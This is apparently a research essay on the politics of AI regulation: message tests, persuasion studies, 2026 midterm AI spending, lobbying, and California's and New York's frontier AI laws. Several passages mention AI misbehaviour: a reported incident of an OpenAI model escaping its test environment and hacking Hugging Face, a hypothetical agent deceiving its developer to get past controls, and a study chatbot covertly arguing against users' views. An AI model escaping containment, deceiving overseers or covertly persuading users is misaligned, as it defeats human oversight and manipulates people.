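Messages about extinction do badly when people compare them with messages about more familiar worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by contacting a representative. Respondents repeatedly saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs came first, messages about children also did well, and existential risk came last of six themes. The study had no control group, so it ranks the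 messages but cannot show that any of them would make people act. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues had already argued on psychological grounds that extinction messages would fail, and some of them work for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public.

A recent incident may have made catastrophe easier to believe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups of American conservatives and liberals, using "dial tests" that record people's reactions as they listen to a message. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which persuaded liberals more than conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced those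 warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants then found future catastrophes much more plausible.

The firm also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. People in the first round had supported specific measures, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for ordinary safety rules without convincing people of extinction risk. They may need to convince people of that risk to win support for a pause, but none of these message tests asked about slowing AI development.

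The evidence on messages about China is thinner. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports an earlier survey experiment on the dangers of an arms race and concludes that communicating those dangers requires explaining the policy trade-offs. Some conservative men in the 2026 focus groups feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but most of these men still supported a binding international agreement.

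### Why effects shrink outside surveys

In a survey experiment, people are paid to read a message and asked for their opinion immediately afterwards. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this makes. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

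The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the question. The eight weeks of occasional arguments moved it by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point.

One reason is that many people never encountered the argument. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, only 60% of the first group had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the whole effect came from those people, their opinions moved by about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the single conversation. Passing remarks must therefore also persuade less than a sustained argument. Effects also fade. When the researchers paid people in a separate test to discuss social media with the chatbot, the change in opinion fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations within three weeks.

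Findings about basic income, or about a chatbot that hides its purpose, may not apply to an open campaign for AI regulation. The pessimistic statement added 6.7 points in Battiston's survey, but its effect would probably be much smaller in an election. Campaigners struggle to reach people. Most participants in the August focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in, although many were horrified when they learned of it. Campaigners also face opponents who answer back, whereas people in most message tests hear only one side.

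### What legislators respond to

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) experimented on legislators at work, which avoided the artificial setting of a survey. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank invited more than 7,300 US state legislative offices to a webinar by email. Each office received one of six versions at random. Each version told a story, offered expert information or only described the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

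Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on links, registrations and attendance. Stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28% compared with the plain description, and they treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 offices had responded to the plain email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Ethics attracted as much interest as economic competition, despite the prominence of competition in official documents. Offices engaged more in states that had not yet passed an AI law and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

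Because the emails were assigned at random, the extra attention can be attributed to their content. The experiment can't establish whether an email changed anyone's view or vote, and staff may have done much of the clicking.

The researchers then invited the same legislators to take a survey, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) reports answers from 129 of them. Given two views to choose between, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously, and the rest chose the view that the benefits were tremendous and the risks manageable. Support for the first view was similar in both parties (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans), but 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Fewer than 2% of those invited replied, presumably the ones most interested in AI,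 and they replied before ChatGPT was released.

Jacobson and colleagues also traced how arguments worked in real debates. In 2019, supporters of an Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first warned of racial bias, but some opponents denied that bias was a problem. After a narrow committee vote, the sponsor emphasised transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The bill then passed unanimously. A single case cannot prove that the new argument won the votes, especially since the content of the bill changed too. But the supporters widened their coalition by giving up part of what they had wanted, a trade-off that message tests do not measure.

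Evidence on national legislators is more limited. In the April 2026 survey, senior congressional staff judged which issues would matter to voters, so the results do not show what the staff or the legislators they worked for wanted from AI policy.

### Views before and after hearing the arguments

Most people answer survey questions about AI policy without having studied it. In a deliberative poll, organisers invite a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, and let them question experts and discuss the issue in small groups. Participants answer the same questions before and after this process. Members of a citizens' assembly also agree on recommendations. If the organisers survey a similar group that does not take part, they can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the week's news.

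*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. The study did not have the other safeguards. At the event, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk on why advanced AI might cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions.

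Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest kept theirs the same. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

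The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its starting estimates were far above the median of 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. One of the two people reporting the results also gave the talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who left early were less convinced, the measured change is too large. The newcomers' shift is still a plausible sign that hearing the case for extinction risk makes people more worried, at least briefly. But Kestin and Soares did not ask the audience to choose between policies, so we don't know whether a higher estimate of the danger made anyone more willing to give up growth to reduce it.

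## What spending, advocacy and election records show

Between elections, politicians hear less from the average survey respondent than from organised groups that lobby, donate, petition and campaign. In the 2026 US midterms, AI companies and their critics both spent heavily, and their filings can be compared with the results.

### Who asks for what

| Group | What it wants government to aim at | What it asks for |
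| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future, a super PAC network with money from AI investors and executives | Rapid AI development | Light regulation, under one national law that overrides state laws |
| Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic and its staff | Safety and transparency while development continues | Stronger safeguards |
| Pause and ban campaigners, such as PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute | Avoiding extinction and loss of control | A halt to the most powerful systems until they are shown to be safe |
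| Trade unions | Secure jobs and a say at work | Bargaining over new technology, and human review of decisions such as dismissals |
| Child-safety groups | Protecting children from chatbots that manipulate or sexualise them | Age checks and limits on companion chatbots |
| The Catholic Church | Human dignity, justice and decent work | Technology that serves people, especially workers and the poor |
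| Residents opposed to data centres | Affordable electricity, clean water and quiet | Local bans, moratoriums and an end to tax breaks |

Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a year after he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". The encyclical brings this concern to Catholics in every country, including the many countries with no AI industry.

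Only the pause campaigners and, to a lesser extent, Public First concentrate on catastrophic risk. A government could give the unions, the child-safety groups and the residents everything they ask for and still race towards superintelligence. But the groups overlap. For example, Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, spent September 2026 on a bus tour against data centres.

### Separating AI money from crypto money

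Many accounts of the midterms put spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries at $250 million, a total that comes from the writer Molly White, who tracks both. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) attributes $170 million of it to cryptocurrency groups, which leaves about $80 million for AI. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) cites an AI-only figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, also from White's tracker.

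By the morning after the vote, the crypto and AI industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). But $64 million of that was crypto money spent against Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, so the total is almost no evidence of how AI spending fared.

The political network Leading the Future started in August 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. Public First, a rival network, formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and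 one for Republicans. Meta runs its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unofficial tracker, lists two of them, which held $65 million in total and had spent nothing by June 2026.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, based on federal records, that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for a Manhattan seat in the House. Other counts for the same race are higher, such as Fortune's (2026) total of $27 million ($19 million for Bores and $8 million against him), which includes spending by other safety-minded groups.

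Spending then fell. A few days before the November election, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

The table lists the main competitive races that White's account links to AI money. Some of the money went into primaries for the same seat.

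| Race | AI money | Spender | Outcome for the Republican |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (primary) | Public First | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
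| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (primary), then $612,000 against her | Leading the Future, then the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Public First | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (primary) | Public First | Won |

Republicans backed with smaller sums in Iowa and Kansas also lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the Republican it backed in Alabama lost too. The candidates' party predicts these outcomes better than their positions on AI policy do.

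### Did the money buy outcomes?

The networks' high win rates in the primaries don't show that their spending changed the results, because donors who want allies in Congress tend to back candidates who are likely to win anyway. At one point Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to CNBC. Public First had lost only with Bores. If each of the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose races were decided had a 95% chance of winning without help, about 25 would be expected to win.

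A better test counts only competitive races, which White's tracker defines as those that forecasters rate a toss-up or leaning to one side (White, in *Election results*). Fairshake, the largest crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks have entered too few competitive races for a useful percentage, and even a good record in them would be inconclusive, because groups also choose which close races to enter.

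The Bores primary is the most informative case. His supporters outspent his opponents by about two to one and he finished second, which is evidence against the idea that the bigger spender wins. Leading the Future can still say that it got the result it wanted. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he said on election night that he would not take direction from either company. If the spending against Bores was meant to keep a supporter of AI rules out of the seat, it failed.

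The spending may have worked in another way. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent on attacks against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would not appear in any filing. The threat is weaker now than it was in the spring. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Donors also do not necessarily get the policies they pay for. Leading the Future funded a committee backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida (WYSU (2026)), but Donalds then spent more than $2 million on a primary advertisement that promised to "protect" the state from data centres (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Most voters would not have known what the donors wanted. Researchers with an advertising library had catalogued more than 175 of the AI groups' advertisements by August. Most did not discuss AI (Arizona Capitol Times (2026)),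 so a candidate who wins with such advertisements has no mandate on AI. In Illinois, for example, the groups ran advertisements promising to fight Trump (Fortune (2026)).

Money may matter more after the election. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. All the supporters had donated to campaigns, but only a randomly chosen group of offices was told this. Senior officials in the offices that were told made themselves available three to four times as often. The experiment measured access rather than how legislators voted, but its random design avoids the problem that donors often give to candidates who are already likely to win.

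The filings also have large gaps. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs, does not have to name its donors, and the unofficial tracker lists $30 million from undisclosed sources. Anthropic stipulated that its donations to the nonprofit must not go to elections, but they can free up the nonprofit's other money for that purpose, so the condition restricts less than it appears to. On the other side, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)). Federal totals also leave out state races, where much of the fight over AI rules takes place.

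### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Companies in the United States must report what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. For 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 in 2023, Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000, and Meta reported more than $24 million. These sums are small beside the super PACs' budgets, but they pay for lobbyists who discuss the wording of bills with the staff who write them.

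The reports do not split spending by subject or record which side a company took. Meta's total covers privacy, competition and children's safety along with AI, so it does not show how much the company spent opposing frontier AI rules, or whether it spent anything supporting such rules.

In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up entries in the EU's transparency register. They found that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, a third more than in 2023. Both groups oppose corporate lobbying, but the entries come from the companies themselves.

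Lobbyists in Brussels seem to have delayed and narrowed AI rules more often than they have stopped them. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. *Time* magazine published the paper in June 2023, after lawmakers had dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose models as high-risk. The lobbying may have influenced them, but they also had their own reasons to regulate uses and models separately. In November 2023, after lobbying by the French developer Mistral and others, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models. They mostly failed, since the final Act has binding duties. The companies that asked in 2025 for a pause in the Act got only the delay to its high-risk duties.

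### Three public letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company that July.

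Two months after the first letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easy to do because it didn't commit them to any action.

Governments took up the sentence more than the request for a pause. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September, and in November the countries at Bletchley Park acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. It is hard to know how much the letters contributed to this attention, because ChatGPT had been released only in November 2022 and ministers would probably have taken an interest in AI anyway.

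The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. Neither the Accord of September 2026 nor the other federal texts since then contain anything like a prohibition. The AI company employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 made a smaller request, for help building the tools for pacing.

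Official language echoed the vaguest of the three letters most clearly, and neither of the two that called for a halt got one. Three letters are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the fact that acknowledging a danger is much easier for a politician than stopping an industry.

### Data centres and the vote against Republicans

Opposition to data centres changed policy much faster. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that it has blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban (Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). On November 3, voters across the country favoured limits in 40 of 41 local measures (The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*,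 2026).

Residents' opposition to data centres did not always succeed. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every council member running for re-election who had supported a data centre in a council vote, but the project went ahead, at least for the time being. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium. The New Republic describes both cases.

It is much less clear whether this anger over data centres decided the midterms. Democrats took both chambers of Congress and at least five governorships. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken tough positions on data centres. But *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists other reasons to expect a Democratic win, including high prices, the war in Iran and the tendency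 of a president's party to lose seats at midterms.

Voters' answers about data centres depended on the question, as they do with AI in general. Exit polls found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)), but in an October NBC News poll, 3% called them the most important issue (Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026)). About four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)). Concern about the economy can include concern about data centres, because many people who dislike them expect them to raise electricity bills. Most Republican voters opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted Republican.

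Humans First tried to isolate the effect of data centres by measuring how far 1,540 counties in 16 states had moved towards the Democrats. Counties with large data centres moved 2.2 percentage points further than others in the same state (Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026)). To account for other possible differences between counties, the group adjusted for population, race, urban or rural status and recent voting trends. Among counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points, the adjusted gap was 0.75 points where a data centre existed and 1.1 points where one was only proposed. Scott (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box*, adds that county totals cannot show whether Republicans switched sides or stayed at home. Republican votes fell and Democratic votes did not rise significantly, which suggests that Republicans stayed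 at home.

An effect of about one point could decide a close race but not produce a national landslide. Comparing counties with and without data centres would miss a statewide turn against Republicans over the issue, because both groups of counties would shift together. Humans First also campaigns on the issue, and says it has found an association, not proof of a cause.

Weak evidence from advertising points the other way. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. *Reason* suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats little to attack. Candidates who were already behind may also have been more willing to try a new theme.

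None of this is good evidence that voters punished anyone over catastrophic risk. In an August survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% the quality of life. A town that bans a data centre protects its water supply, but the developer may build the same computing power in the next county. Bans slow AI only if enough places adopt them, and they then slow both safe and dangerous uses.

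### Do governments follow opinion?

The best-known study of this question, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy. Gilens and Page checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated support for it among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded the positions of major interest groups. When their model included all three, the views of middle-income people had almost no independent effect on policy, while those of affluent people and interest groups had substantial effects.

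Critics accept Gilens and Page's data but dispute their conclusions. Middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things, so their influence is hard to separate in the model. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that the model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found only 185 cases where majorities of the two groups disagreed, and the middle got its way in 47% of them. Gilens and Page reply that ordinary people who win only when the rich agree with them have no real power. That is a fair point about democracy, but the critics' numbers matter more for predicting policy.

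Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time, because the American system makes any change hard. This finding is less disputed and probably more relevant to AI, where the status quo is that companies may build what they like unless a law stops them. Inertia therefore favours fast development, though it would favour caution in a country where developers needed a licence for each large model.

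Reviews of research on opinion and policy also generally find that governments respond more when people care a lot about an issue, and AI has barely registered in Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem. The two AI disputes of 2026 fit this pattern. Residents cared intensely about data centres and could often vote on the question directly, and candidates in both parties retreated within months (Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026)). Large majorities have wanted more regulation of frontier AI for years, but the federal government has produced voluntary commitments.

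### Voters and prevention

Even a government that follows voters closely may neglect prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the counties' votes for president between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but gave it no detectable reward for preparedness spending, although by the paper's estimate each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

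On those figures, a president who spends $1 billion on preparedness prevents $15 billion of damage but gains no votes, while one who waits and sends cheques to flooded towns does gain votes. Voters need not be foolish for this to happen, because a cheque is easier to see than the damage a flood defence prevents.

Testing frontier models has the same weakness, since its success would consist of attacks and accidents that never happen. The problem may be worse for AI policy than for natural disasters. Floods and hurricanes recur, so a county can learn from the last one, and relief follows all but the worst disasters. After a large enough AI catastrophe, there might be no relief for voters to reward.

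Healy and Malhotra studied spending that most voters had probably never heard of, so their result doesn't show whether people would reward prevention they could see. For example, a politician who blocked a named model after a public test failure could point voters to that decision.

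## State AI laws and the fight over federal pre-emption

While the federal government relied on voluntary commitments, California and New York passed the first American laws on frontier AI. Legislators in both states first proposed barring companies from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but the final laws mostly require disclosure. Industry allies in Washington then tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

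These episodes left a good record of who did what and when, the reasons people gave, and how drafts changed after lobbying. The record can't establish what a governor would have done without the lobbying.

### California's first attempt

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers could not start training a model until they had a way to shut it down completely. They also needed a written safety plan and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. They could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

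The bill would also have let the state's attorney general seek penalties for violations that caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a repeat, with damages on top. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety plan with those of companies with similar models, which would have given developers a reason not to be the most careless in the industry.

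Wiener's supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, and Elon Musk. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta raised concerns and that OpenAI wanted federal rules instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature. Some of the most prominent opponents were Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi and eight California members of the House.

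Wiener weakened the bill in August to get it through the Assembly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), he dropped a penalty for perjury, changed the legal standard of care and gave up a planned state agency for frontier models. He said the changes took account of concerns from Anthropic, which had asked the state to punish companies for causing catastrophes instead of policing them beforehand. His statement is good evidence that the company's lobbying changed the text. Anthropic's chief executive then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024).

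The Assembly passed the bill by about three to one, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller models proved just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings and was not based on enough evidence about where AI was heading.

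### From prevention to disclosure

Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier AI. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which took no position on any bill and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Its main principles covered transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and the reporting of harmful incidents. None of them included new liability or a power to block releases.

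The group also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. California adopted the weaker law after this evidence emerged.

Wiener based SB 53 on the group's advice, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares SB 1047 with the final text of SB 53, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

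| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down any covered model it controls | No duty |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care; published with redactions | Developer sets its own thresholds, publishes the plan and must follow it |
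| Outside audit | Every year | None required; the plan describes any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Money at stake | Up to 30% of training compute costs, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
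| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models approves updated thresholds | No new board; a state department recommends updates |

SB 53 kept the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, along with plans for a public computing cluster for researchers. It dropped the shutdown duty, the release ban, the audits and the special liability. It doesn't protect developers from ordinary negligence suits, but it no longer defines careful development for the courts.

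The clauses that SB 53 kept from SB 1047 are narrower. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires them to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer would generally have to report this under SB 53 only if the agent had also deceived the developer to get past the developer's controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

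SB 53 adds a requirement that companies send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This matters because a company may use its most capable models for months before releasing them.

The stated goal changed along with the duties. The findings in SB 1047 gave the state an essential role in "avoiding the most severe risks", whereas those in SB 53 state an intention to create more transparency. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the new law as both boosting innovation and protecting public safety.

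Newsom's stated reasons for the veto do not fully explain this change. He had objected to a threshold based on computing power, but SB 53 uses the same 10^26 operations and still applies regardless of where a model is used. It replaces the $100 million cost test with a revenue test, under which only companies with revenue above $500 million a year have the fullest duties. The documents fit two explanations. Newsom may have found a crude threshold tolerable when crossing it means publishing documents, but not when it means a ban or a large penalty, or he may mainly have wanted lighter duties.

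Opposition to SB 53 was also narrower. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists eight opponents, all business associations, and more than 40 supporters, including the state's labour federation and the children's group Common Sense Media. One trade association still argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that the law could push AI development out of California.

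Anthropic warned in its 2024 letter that if a law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 goes slightly further, since a company can be fined for breaking its own plan. But the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising little.

### New York takes a similar path

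New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. State senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores sponsored it, and the AI industry later spent heavily to keep Bores out of Congress. The bill resembled SB 1047. According to the National Law Review, it barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion of damage. It also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the results, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

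Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after the technology industry lobbied her (Ha, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, 2025). In December 2025, she signed the original bill on condition that the legislature amend it the following year, a common practice in New York. In a memorandum, she objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The timing is consistent with the industry having persuaded her, but she may have objected anyway.

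Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments replaced much of the original text with California's wording, including the sentence about creating more transparency. They also removed the release ban and the compulsory audit, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

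Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. The remaining differences make New York's law somewhat stricter. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and requires large developers to disclose their main owners. A new office in New York's financial regulator can also add reporting rules without new legislation, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's main definitions.

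The similar outcomes in California and New York do not show that disclosure is the most any state could pass. Hochul used California's law as a template, so the two outcomes are not independent. Majorities in both legislatures had also voted for stronger duties, which suggests that the governors were the main obstacle. But legislators may find it easier to vote for a strict bill if they expect the governor to soften it.

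### The moratorium that failed 99 to 1

Pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, House Republicans added a pre-emption clause to a large tax and spending bill. The clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI, without creating federal rules to replace them. The House passed the bill with the clause in it by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later said she would have voted against the bill if she had known about the clause.

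Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass with a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the House's moratorium on state AI laws into a condition on federal money for broadband, so a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general opposed the House's moratorium or the Senate's version.

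Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, held out for protections for musicians and children. Her state had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had worked for years on children's online safety. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted state laws on both subjects, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that this condition could cancel the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

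The vote count exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. The deal had already collapsed and the moratorium was going to fail, so its supporters had little reason to defend it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Their failure to get a simple majority for even the five-year version is a better measure of the opposition.

### Why children and musicians mattered more than catastrophe

A ten-year ban on state AI laws threatened laws that had already passed, and the people those laws protected could call their senators. Parents could testify about how chatbots had harmed their children, and musicians could play AI imitations of their work. No one could give similar testimony about an AI catastrophe. There were also few laws on frontier AI to defend, because California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and had not yet signed SB 53.

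Some conservatives who disliked regulation joined the opposition on states' rights grounds, because they disliked Washington overruling their own governors even more. A senator could oppose the moratorium for any one of these reasons without accepting the others. Opponents needed to agree only that the moratorium was bad, but to pass a law on frontier AI they would have to agree on what developers must do. The 99 votes are therefore weak evidence of support for regulating catastrophic risk.

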